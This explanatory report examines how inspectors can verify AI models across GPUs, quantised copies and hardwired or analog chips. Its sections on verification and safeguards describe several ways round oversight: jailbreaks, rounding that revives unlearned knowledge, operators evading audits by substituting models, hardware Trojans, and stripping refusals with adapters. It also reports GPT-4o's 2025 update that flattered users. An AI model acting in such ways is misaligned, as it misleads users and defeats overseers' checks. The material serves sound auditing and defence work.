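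The order in which the program adds numbers depends on how many users' requests are in a batch. When the batch is large, the program can give each processor whole sums to work out. When it is small, that would leave some processors idle, so the program splits each sum among several of them and combines the parts at the end. Users can't see how many other people are using the service, so the answers seem to them to vary at random.

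Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and always took the most likely token. The runs produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Both phrases are harmless, but a harmful answer could be just as rare. An inspector who always tests with the same batch size might never see it, no matter how often she repeats the prompt.

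The lab fixed this by rewriting the relevant programs to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 with the first repeatable version. A better attention program cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang.

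The remedy makes one kind of machine agree with itself. A different GPU or a new software version can still give a different answer.

### How far do different GPUs disagree?

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion weights in 12 settings each, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They always took the most likely token, so in exact arithmetic each model's 12 runs would have matched. The table gives their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before answering. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems and MATH500 has 500.

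| Number format | Spread of AIME'24 scores (standard deviation) | Spread of MATH500 scores | Typical spread in answer length on AIME'24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer rounding) | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 (32 bits) | 0 | 0.12 points | 0 |

Nine points on AIME'24 is a little under three problems, so the test's small size makes the effect look larger than it is. On MATH500, over 90% of the problems produced different text in at least two of the BF16 settings, but the differences mostly cancelled out and the overall score moved by only about a point. Models that answered without long reasoning varied less on AIME'24, with scores differing by just under two points.

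The text changes where two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The runs therefore produced different words, and their texts stayed different from then on.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how common such ties are. They ran three models on three generations of Nvidia GPU. At about 1% of positions, the most likely token was no more than about 10% likelier than the runner-up. With BF16, moving to another GPU typically changed that ratio by about 6%. These figures imply that very roughly 0.3% of tokens flip. If each token flips with probability p, the chance that an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere is

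1 − (1 − p)^L

which for p = 0.003 is 26% after 100 tokens and 95% after 1,000. This fits what Cooper and colleagues saw. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems got different text on at least two of the three GPUs.

More precise arithmetic makes flips proportionally rarer, but some scores will always be close enough for rounding to change which is higher. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits and calculate in 32, but Cooper and colleagues found that up to 0.5% of problems still diverged with this approach. Cooper and colleagues' method fixes the order of addition. It also avoids the GPU's fast matrix circuits, because Nvidia doesn't document how they round and the rounding differs between generations. It uses the ordinary 32-bit circuits, which follow a published standard that specifies every bit of the result. With this method, the matrix multiplications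 they tested gave identical bits on all three GPUs, and only one problem across 12 combinations of model and test still came out differently. They traced the difference to the attention calculation, which their method doesn't cover.

Some apparent differences between hardware have other causes. The prompt for Llama 3.2, one of the models, normally includes the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that when a set of runs went past midnight, the date changed and up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to diverge between GPUs, although none really did.

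Hardware differences affect some findings much more than others. Once two runs have chosen different words, comparing their activations is pointless because they are processing different texts. An inspector can avoid this by feeding both machines the same fixed text, so that the activations differ only by rounding. An effect as large as the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" in the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku should then hold on both machines, but a claim about which token the model will write when two are nearly tied may not.

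### Faults on a single platform

Rounding differences are small and expected, but some users of Claude had a different problem in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for answers of the same quality on all three. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how three faults kept the company from meeting that aim.

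From 5 August, one fault caused Anthropic's system to send some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. The fault was unrelated to the type of chip. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine change to how the company spread its traffic, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

The other two faults occurred only on TPUs. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters. The company reversed the change on 2 September.

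The last fault took longer to understand. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most likely token when it should always have picked it. Some steps ran in 16 bits and others in 32, so different steps ranked different tokens as most likely. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

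The fault was in the step that turns the network's scores into a token, so an inspector with a perfect copy of the weights would have found nothing wrong, and the copy would have answered normally on GPUs. Observing the bug could also change it, because its behaviour depended on unrelated things such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

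This is one company's account of its own errors, and it doesn't measure how much worse the answers became. But it is good evidence that the software around a network needs inspecting too.

### Does a model still refuse after rounding?

The examples so far used the same weights on both machines, but quantisation changes the weights. When 0.9 and 1.1 in the tiny XOR network both became 1, an inspector could no longer tell from a "yes" output which input was on. Testing the answers would not reveal this loss, because they were still correct.

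Rounding can also change answers that matter for safety. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies. One test measured how easily a model's refusal breaks down once a reply has begun to comply. The other used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, and let the model begin its own reply.

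| Model | Change in harmful replies, first test | Change in compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points, not significant |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points, not significant | +3.8 points, not significant after correction for multiple tests |

The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B was less safe in one test. The 4-bit Llama seemed safer in the other, but it also refused more harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Kaya used 8-bit copies as a control. These changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts in the first test, but in both directions, and no overall rate changed significantly.

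Kaya built further copies to test whether the rounding itself caused the shifts or any disturbance of that size would have done the same. Some had random errors as large as the rounding errors, and one had every rounding error reversed. In the tiny network, the reversed copy would have weights of 0.8 in place of 0.9 and 1.2 in place of 1.1. The two "yes" outputs would then be 0.3 and 0.7, further apart than in the original, although each weight moved by the same amount as in the rounded copy.

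The random copies moved the rates both up and down, with an average change close to zero. The reversed copies moved them in the opposite direction from the real rounding, though neither reversal was statistically significant on its own. The pattern of rounding errors therefore seems to determine which way a model shifts. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression has sometimes weakened refusal and sometimes strengthened it.

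Developers often judge a rounded model by how well it predicts text, but that check would have missed some of these changes. A Llama copy with only half the rounding error predicted text almost exactly as well as the original, yet its rate of complying with jailbreaks was 5.8 points lower. However, the 4-bit format Q4_K_M shifted neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya found nothing that predicts which copies will shift and recommends comparing each one with its original.

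The sizes of these effects are uncertain because an automated judge scored most replies and Kaya was the only human rater. Based on the human ratings, harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B increased by 19.4 points rather than 6.2, with a margin of error from 6 to 33. Larger models may behave differently.

### Forgotten knowledge can come back

Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge, such as copyrighted text or dangerous instructions, from a finished model. This process, called unlearning, usually makes small changes to the weights, which rounding can reverse.

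Suppose a developer lowers the tiny network's weight of 1.1 to 1.02, which reduces the output for (0, 1) from 0.6 to 0.52. Rounding the weights to the nearest 0.25 turns both 1.1 and 1.02 into 1.0, so the rounded copy of the edited network is identical to the rounded copy of the original.

An edit survives only if it carries the weight across a rounding boundary, such as the one at 1.125. For weights spread evenly between boundaries, the chance of this is

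size of the edit ÷ size of the rounding step

as long as the edit is smaller than the step. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that after standard unlearning methods, more than 99.9% of weights round to the same 4-bit value as before. By this formula, the typical edit was less than a thousandth of a step.

Rounding a model's weights can restore knowledge that the model was trained to forget. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that, on a collection of news articles, unlearned models had about 13% of the target knowledge at full precision and about 54% after rounding to 4 bits. An inspector who tested only the original file would not have seen that the deployed copy had regained much of this knowledge.

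Developers can prevent much of this if they plan for it. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates the edits in selected layers, so that more of them cross a rounding boundary. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a score for remaining knowledge of the news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8 after 4-bit rounding. On a similar test with books, it fell from 30.9 to 25.5. The forgetting mostly held, but tests of the full-precision model alone could not have shown this.

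If a company used unlearning to remove knowledge from a model and then rounded the model's weights to 3 or 6 bits for a hardwired chip such as HC1, any knowledge that came back would be in the chip's wiring. The return of that knowledge therefore matters more for a hardwired chip than for a file.

### Do an inspector's labels still fit?

Inspectors often work with features like those for Texas and California. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tests whether features found in a model still work in a rounded version of it. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features.

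Duan left the autoencoder unchanged and gave the original and rounded models the same text. For each feature, he then calculated the correlation between its values in the two models, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9 and counted as "damaged" if it was below 0.5. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google:

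| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Features damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% |

Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, showed nearly the same pattern. Weak features were the most fragile. At 6 bits, 92% of Gemma's features in the top quarter by peak value survived, compared with only 5% in the bottom quarter. Gemma rounded to 7 bits predicted text slightly better than the original, even though almost a fifth of its features had changed noticeably.

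These numbers probably overstate the problem for rounded models in real use. Duan used a simple form of rounding, while common methods choose the rounded values more carefully. The original Gemma also predicted his test text unusually badly, so the setup may not have suited it. The results also depend on the cut-off. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 raises feature survival on Pythia at 6 bits from 62% to 80%. Duan didn't test whether the changed features still had the same effects on the model's answers.

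A low correlation can also mean that the autoencoder no longer fits the model, even if the model has lost nothing. The model might represent the same concept in a slightly different pattern, which a newly trained autoencoder could find. Kaya cites a study in which the pattern of activations most responsible for refusal hardly changed at 8 bits or with one careful 4-bit method. But some small models do lose knowledge. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found 4-bit copies that could still use rare words well enough in writing but had become significantly worse at defining them.

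On the safest reading, an inspector can reuse her labels at 8 bits after a quick check but should retest them at 4 bits. Silent Alarm proposes one such test, which uses the Jacobian lens to compare how a model internally recognises danger at different precisions.

### Which findings carry over?

**A bit-exact twin of a digital chip** is the best case, because every finding about the twin also holds for the chip. Such a twin is fairly easy to build when the chip uses whole-number arithmetic. As long as no total is too large for the circuit, the hardwired version of the tiny network never rounds, so the order of addition doesn't matter. For a chip that uses floating-point numbers, the twin has to copy every rounding step in the right order. Cooper and colleagues describe a program, Hawkeye, that does this for the undocumented matrix circuits in three generations of Nvidia GPU, but it is about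 ten times slower.

If an operator records what went into the chip, including any adapters and the random numbers used to pick tokens, an inspector can use a twin like this to replay the run in software and read every activation the chip didn't expose. Taalas should be able to build one for HC1, but outsiders would first need the unpublished details of its number format. The twin reproduces only the chip's design, so it can't reveal manufacturing defects or faults in the surrounding software like those at Anthropic.

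If two copies of a network have the same weights but round their sums differently, for example because they run on different GPUs, findings about averages and about large effects on fixed text should carry over from one to the other, but exact transcripts won't. Testing for rare behaviours takes many runs on both machines.

If the twin has more precise weights than the chip, the inspector is studying a different network. The evidence suggests that little changes when the chip's weights are rounded to 8 bits, but at 4 bits she should check refusals, unlearning and feature labels again. Anyone with access to the final weights can fix the mismatch by building the twin from the rounded weights instead of the originals.

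**An analog device** has no exact twin, because its weights differ from their intended values by different amounts on every copy and its outputs are noisy. Kaya's random errors give a rough idea of how this could affect behavior. Rounding to 16 evenly spaced levels produces a typical error of about 4% of the largest weight, and Büchel and colleagues trained their models to withstand errors of 2% to 3%. The six copies of Llama-3.2-3B with random errors ranged from complying with jailbreaks 7.3 points less often than the original to 6.5 points more often. Part of that spread is measurement error, and noise-aware training might reduce the rest. Still, two analog chips programmed from the same file could plausibly differ by several points in how often they refuse, even if the average chip matched the twin.

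An inspector can allow for this by simulating many copies of the network with different random errors and trusting only what holds in nearly all of them. The looser rule for "off", for example, held in both imperfect versions of the tiny network. She would still have to test each device's behaviour, because the simulation describes a typical chip rather than the particular one she is inspecting.

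## How can one check that the running network is the one that was inspected?

After an inspector approves a file of weights, and before anyone uses the network, other people copy the file, convert it for a particular machine, and either load it or have a factory build the network in hardware. Each of these steps can change the network, by accident or on purpose.

| Step | What could differ afterwards | How to check | Status |
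|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the file | Someone has altered or swapped it | Hash and signature | In use |
| Conversion and compilation | Rounded weights, merged operations, a different prompt format | Inspect the converted version, or repeat the conversion and compare hashes | Possible with existing tools |
| Loading into a computer | A different file, or an extra adapter | Attestation | In use for hardware and firmware; research designs cover the weights |
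| Manufacture of a digital chip | Wrong layout, altered photomask, defects | Layout comparison, test inputs, destructive examination | In use for ordinary chips; only proposed for checking approved weights |
| Programming an analog device | Every weight, slightly | Statistical tests | Only proposed for language models |
| Operation | Another model, hidden instructions, a faulty way of picking tokens | Re-running sampled outputs | Demonstrated, and used in at least one training run |

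### Checking the file

A cryptographic hash is a short number that a program calculates from a whole file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash whatever the size of the file. The inspector calculates the hash of the approved weights and publishes it. Anyone who later receives a copy of the weights repeats the calculation and compares the results. If a single bit has changed, the two hashes will look unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

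A matching hash doesn't show who published the file, so publishers add a digital signature. The format from OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, lists the hash of every file in a model and puts one signature on the list. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs every model in its NGC catalogue this way. Its serving software compares checksums automatically after a download, but customers have to check the signature themselves.

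Even a harmless conversion changes the hash, so the approved file's hash can't be used to verify the converted file. Researchers have shown that a model can pass inspection before conversion and behave differently after it. The inspector should test the converted version and publish its hash too. If the conversion software always produces the same output from the same input, she can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. A match shows that the converted file came from the approved one, but not that it is safe.

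### Checking what the computer loaded

Customers of an online service never receive the file. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested three unofficial resellers that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They compared answers from 24 of the resellers' endpoints (addresses, each advertised as serving a particular model) with the known response patterns of various models, and 11 failed this check. On a test of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that such evidence supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it. The results also offer little evidence about official providers.

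Attestation is a more direct check, in which trusted hardware signs a statement of what a computer has loaded. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how it works on NVIDIA's GPUs. Each GPU combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to make a signing key. On request, it returns a signed report with hashes of its firmware and settings. The verifier confirms that the chip is genuine by following a chain of five certificates from the GPU back to NVIDIA, then compares each hash with a list of allowed values.

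This identifies the GPU but not the model. *Attestable Audit* (2026) also identifies the model, using a serving program that runs in a protected part of the computer. The program's code is public, and the hardware measures it as it starts. The program then hashes the weights it loads and adds the hash to the signed evidence. An inspector can compare that hash with the approved one while the weights stay secret. In a similar design, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the verifier also supplies a fresh random number that the signed statement must contain, so an operator can't reuse an old statement.

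Protecting the computer in this way slows the model only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. A model's owner can also encrypt the weights and release the key only after the checks succeed, as NVIDIA's *Attestation* explains.

A hash made at startup can't reveal a later change, so the check is reliable only while the protected memory stays protected. *AttestLLM* (2025), a system for models that run on people's own devices, rechecks a few layers at regular intervals while the model generates text.

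The verifier must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) acknowledges. In 2024 researchers used tampered memory modules to defeat AMD's version of this protection. AMD had to issue an update in response to the attack, called BadRAM. Attacks that need physical access matter a great deal here because the operator whose claims the inspector is checking usually owns the machines.

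### Running the answers again

An inspector who has the weights can recompute some of the operator's answers on a machine she trusts and compare the results. She needs to allow a tolerance, because machines running the same network can round differently.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the operator save a small fingerprint of the model's activations. Once every 32 tokens, the program takes the 128 largest values in the final layer, because rounding affects large values least. To save space, it stores a curve through them. For example, if position 2 holds the value 5 and position 4 holds 9, the line y = 2x + 1 passes through both points, so two numbers can replace four. With 128 values, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes.

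The inspector feeds the finished text through her own copy in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token. She then compares her 128 largest values with the fingerprint. The answer fails if more than 38 differ in their exponent (the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size) or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

Across different GPUs and attention programs, honest runs had at most 28 such mismatches. A hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67, and a different model at least 125. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives, but they chose the limits after looking at errors from the same experiments, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. They also found it hard to distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic and expect slight retraining to be difficult to detect.

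The method has had some practical use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run in which untrusted computers generated text for a reward. Validators checked random samples, and the computers' owners didn't know which ones would be checked, so they had a reason to be honest throughout.

An activation fingerprint does not prove that the approved model wrote the text. An operator could generate an answer with a cheaper model, run the finished text through the approved one, and submit a valid fingerprint. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap by checking how the operator picked each token. Many programs add a random number to every token's score and pick the token with the highest total. If the inspector knows the seed, the starting number for the random generator, she can reproduce those random numbers.

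Suppose the inspector's totals for three tokens are 5.1, 5.0 and 2.0. If the operator reports the second token, the gap from the highest total is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If he reports the third, the gap is 3.1. She averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest machines. The table shows how well this method detected changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest machines included different GPUs. The scores count only performance with at most 1% false alarms, and they are scaled so that 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

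| Change | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attention cache rounded to 8 bits | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 (slightly more random choices) | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Karvonen and colleagues report a score above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit rounding after 300 tokens, but they calculate that score without a limit on false alarms. In this setting, the method completely missed the small change in temperature, though it detected the change when both sides used the same hardware. A second version compares compressed activations instead and detects 4-bit rounding from about four tokens, but it has the same gap as TOPLOC.

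The token method adds no work for the operator, but the inspector needs the weights, the seed and the exact rule for picking tokens. She doesn't need the seed if the operator always picks the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues used this simpler version to audit five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched its advertised 8-bit format. Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest company could pass such an audit by running the advertised network only when customers ask for the most likely token.

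### Removing the tolerance

Any tolerance for differences in output leaves room for small changes to the network. Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that inspectors often don't need one. The operator would have to record the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among GPUs, and the batch size at each step. Using these records, a program on ordinary processors reproduced, to the last bit, the results that four types of NVIDIA GPU computed for Qwen3-4B's layers. The method hasn't been tested on other makers' chips, and a few programs for rounded weights add numbers in an unpredictable order, which makes exact repetition impossible.

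Rerunning everything would be far too expensive, so the inspector takes a random sample. If a fraction p of the operator's records is false and she checks k of them, her chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record about 96% of the time. Cankaya's estimates imply that around 30 server processors could run that many checks daily for a large service. But if an operator changes only one answer in a million, the same number of checks will find a changed answer about 0.3% of the time. Sampling can therefore catch a company that cuts costs on many requests, but will probably miss a rare, targeted change.

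Outsiders can't rerun a closed model, but a zero-knowledge proof would let its owner show that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the 2024 system zkLLM needs up to 15 minutes per proof for models of up to 13 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reaches 70 billion weights by proving only sampled parts of the calculation, so a false calculation in the rest could go undetected. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for proofs that anyone can check on an ordinary processor. In all such schemes the owner first commits to a set of weights, and someone still has to confirm that those are the weights the inspector approved.

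### Checking a hardwired chip

Before manufacture, a hardwired chip is a layout file that describes the shapes on every photomask. Designers already use software to compare layouts with circuit diagrams, and a similar program could turn the wiring back into weights. In the tiny network's digital circuit, the two connections for h1 stand for 8 and 1, so the weight is 9. The recovered weights are exact numbers, so the inspector could hash them and compare the hash with that of the approved, rounded weights. Nobody seems to have published such a check for a language model, and checking HC1 this way would require knowing its encoding, which Taalas keeps secret.

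A chip made from a correct layout can still contain errors. Factories test finished chips on inputs whose correct outputs are known, and an inspector could calculate those outputs with a bit-exact software twin. If the tiny network's weight of 11 came out as 12, the output for (0, 1) would be 7 instead of 6. The answer would still be "yes", so the test would catch the error only if it checked the number as well.

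**A suitable test mode would let an inspector read back every weight without damaging the chip.** If she feeds a 1 into one input of a matrix and 0 into all the others, the outputs are the weights on that input. Reading the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B this way would take about 850,000 tests. She would need a path into each matrix and a path out before the activation function, and Taalas hasn't said whether its HC1 chip has these paths.

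These tests could still miss a hardware Trojan, a circuit that someone has added to change the chip's behaviour under rare conditions. A laboratory can look for one by photographing the chip's layers, as it would to read the weights from a mask ROM. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes comparing these images with those of a chip known to be good, and *EVHA* (2022) proposes software that finds added, missing or changed parts. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines changes that are hard to see in such images.

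The examination destroys the chip, so it can cover only a sample. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a dishonest factory could use a second set of masks for part of a batch. If 1% of the chips are altered, examining five gives about a 5% chance of finding an altered one, and a 95% chance would require examining 299.

Rewritable memory needs a separate check. HC1 keeps its adapters in SRAM, so an operator could change the model's behaviour after the wiring had passed every test. The chip or its server should hash each adapter when someone loads it and include the hash in a signed statement. The inspector must also approve the adapter together with the fixed weights, because she can't judge its effect from the adapter alone. Regenerating sampled outputs on a twin and comparing the results would check the wiring, the adapter and the surrounding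 software together.

### Why can't anyone hash an analog network?

Two hashes match only if their inputs are identical bit for bit, but two measurements of one conductance differ slightly. Rounding the measurements first doesn't solve this. A weight near 0.95 might read as 0.949 once and then 0.951, which round to 0.9 and 1.0. If only one in a million of 8 billion weights were that close to a boundary, about 8,000 could change between readings. An engineer can hash the file used to program the device, but that hash identifies the intended weights, not the ones in the cells.

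Noisy measurements can still show which of two known files someone loaded. Suppose the files differ by 0.003 in each of a million weights and the measurement errors are typically 0.03. Measuring one weight is then too imprecise to tell the files apart. But the inspector can take each measurement's deviation from the first file, count it as positive if it is toward the second file and negative otherwise, and average over all million weights. If the errors are independent, this reduces the error to about 0.00003. The method works only if she can measure the cells and has both files, and it wouldn't help her find an unknown change to a few weights.

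An inspector who can only test behaviour can check whether the device's behaviour falls within the range shown by simulated copies with random errors. That range may be wide. Random errors shifted compliance with jailbreaks by several points in either direction in Kaya's copies of Llama-3.2-3B, so a deliberate change that raised compliance by five points could pass unnoticed.

She can also estimate an upper limit on how often the device gives harmful answers. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce none, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1% for prompts of the same kind. This limit wouldn't cover harmful answers set off by a trigger phrase that never occurs in such prompts.

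The errors that rule out a hash also help to identify a particular device. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first imperfect copy of the tiny network gives 0.382 and 0.644, while the second gives 0.445 and 0.578. An inspector who recorded these outputs could later check that the device in use is the one she tested. As the conductances drift, though, the device's outputs diverge from her record, and she has to test its behaviour again.

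## Who can change, copy or withdraw a network in each form?

An inspector who finds a fault can usually only report it. Someone else has to correct the network or withdraw it, and how soon they can do so depends on the network's form and on who has the machine.

### How long does a correction take?

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was sure something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. This reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users had the old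 model back by Tuesday and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, and none of them had to do anything to get the correction.

OpenAI replaced the faulty weights with an older set, rather than repairing them, while it was still working out the cause. Its early assessment was that several changes had together caused the fault, although each had looked useful separately. One of them rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings.

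Taalas promises working cards two months after it receives a model's weights. That is about 60 times as long as the rollback, but the two periods cover different work. OpenAI already had the weights it wanted, whereas Taalas's two months exclude the time needed to produce corrected weights and to install the new cards. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* adds that changing two metal layers helps only with chips that haven't left the factory, so chips already in use keep their old weights.

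A provider that runs hardwired chips in its own data centre could still react within a day. OpenAI's Sunday change to the system prompt would have worked on such a chip too, because a system prompt is only text. To copy Monday's rollback, the provider would need spare GPUs to run the older weights, or it would need to have kept the cards that held the previous model. Pareekh Jain, an analyst interviewed by Network World, expects buyers to keep programmable GPUs for work that changes often.

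A chip inside a device that someone has bought is harder to correct. Suppose a million devices each give 20 answers a day, and a fault makes one answer in a million harmful, which results in 20 harmful answers a day. A correction after five days, about as long as OpenAI needed from the start of its release, would limit the total to 100. If the maker needs two months to produce new chips, the total reaches 1,200 before the first owner can replace a device. If a tenth of the owners never replace theirs, two harmful answers a day continue for as long as those devices work.

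The maker can send an adapter to connected devices sooner, but an adapter counteracts a fault without removing the faulty weights from the wiring. HC1 keeps its adapters in SRAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so the device must reload them at every start. An owner who blocks the reload gets the original network back.

Rewritable analog devices fall between software and hardwired chips. An engineer can reprogram one without replacing it, but if the network relies on the peculiarities of its own device, as in Hinton's "mortal computation", the maker might have to retrain each device separately. Changing an analog network that was fixed at manufacture means replacing the device, as with a hardwired chip.

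The table compares the digital forms and separates the two places where a hardwired chip might be.

| Power | Closed model on a provider's GPUs | Open-weight file | Hardwired chip in a provider's data centre | Hardwired chip in a sold device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a fault | The provider loads other weights, in about a day | The developer can publish a new version, but users choose whether to switch | The provider changes prompts, filters and adapters quickly; new weights need new chips | The maker can send prompts, filters and adapters to connected devices; new weights need new hardware |
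| Removing safeguards | The provider, and customers if it sells them fine-tuning | Anyone with the file | The provider, and customers if it accepts their adapters | The owner, as far as she can control the device's software and adapter memory |
| Copying the model | The provider, or a thief who gets into its machines | Anyone | Anyone who has the original file or can read the weights from a chip | The same people, and owners have chips to examine |
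| Withdrawing it | The provider, at once | Nobody | The provider, at once | The maker can recall devices, but owners have to return them |
| Monitoring its use | The provider | Nobody can see all of it | The provider | Nobody, unless the device reports to its maker |

### Are hardwired chips like open-weight models?

The 2026 essay *AI baked into silicon* argues that a hardwired chip shares many security properties with an open-weight model. Nobody centrally oversees or logs its use, nobody can revoke access, and the manufacturer can't send an update if the model turns out to have a dangerous ability. But the essay gives two reasons to think the chip is safer. The chip's weights are harder to alter, and anyone who wants to misuse it needs a physical chip, whereas one person can send an open-weight file to millions.

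This comparison suits a chip in a sold device much better than one in a data centre, where the provider can log every request to a hardwired chip and close a customer's account, just as it can with a GPU. HC1 is so far a data-centre chip, since Taalas has offered it as an online service, and heise online reports that the company is aiming at data centres rather than devices that work offline. An HC1 card also draws about 200 watts, so a phone battery, which holds roughly 15 watt-hours, would run it at full power for less than five minutes. The AI glasses and hearing aids in the essay would need much smaller chips.

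**Who has the chip therefore matters more than how the factory stored the weights.** Possession also matters for the filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. A provider can update its filters at any time. In a sold device, a filter is usually a program on an ordinary processor next to the chip, and an owner who controls that processor can skip it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same weakness in open-weight models, whose users can trivially disable external filters.

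Filtering the output of a very fast chip could be expensive even for a provider. Suppose the filter is another model with 8 billion weights, which needs about 16 billion operations for each token it reads. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so it could check at most about 62,000 tokens a second, the output of three or four HC1 cards. With a smaller filter, an H100 could check the output of more cards. Hardwiring the filter would also make it fast, but then the provider couldn't update it when attackers found a way around it.

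### Can someone remove the safeguards?

Bengio and colleagues write that a user can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it for a harmful purpose, undoing its safety training, or deleting the code that blocks harmful uses. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse the techniques meant to prevent such harmful training. Users have already made thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards disabled, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

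Nobody can retrain the weights in a hardwired chip, which is an advantage, but an attacker may not need to. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most refusals from Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200, using low-rank adapters, the kind HC1 supports. The essay acknowledges that an attacker could use the chip's adapter memory to remove guardrails. It predicts that this would be harder than fine-tuning an open-weight model, but that any working method would spread.

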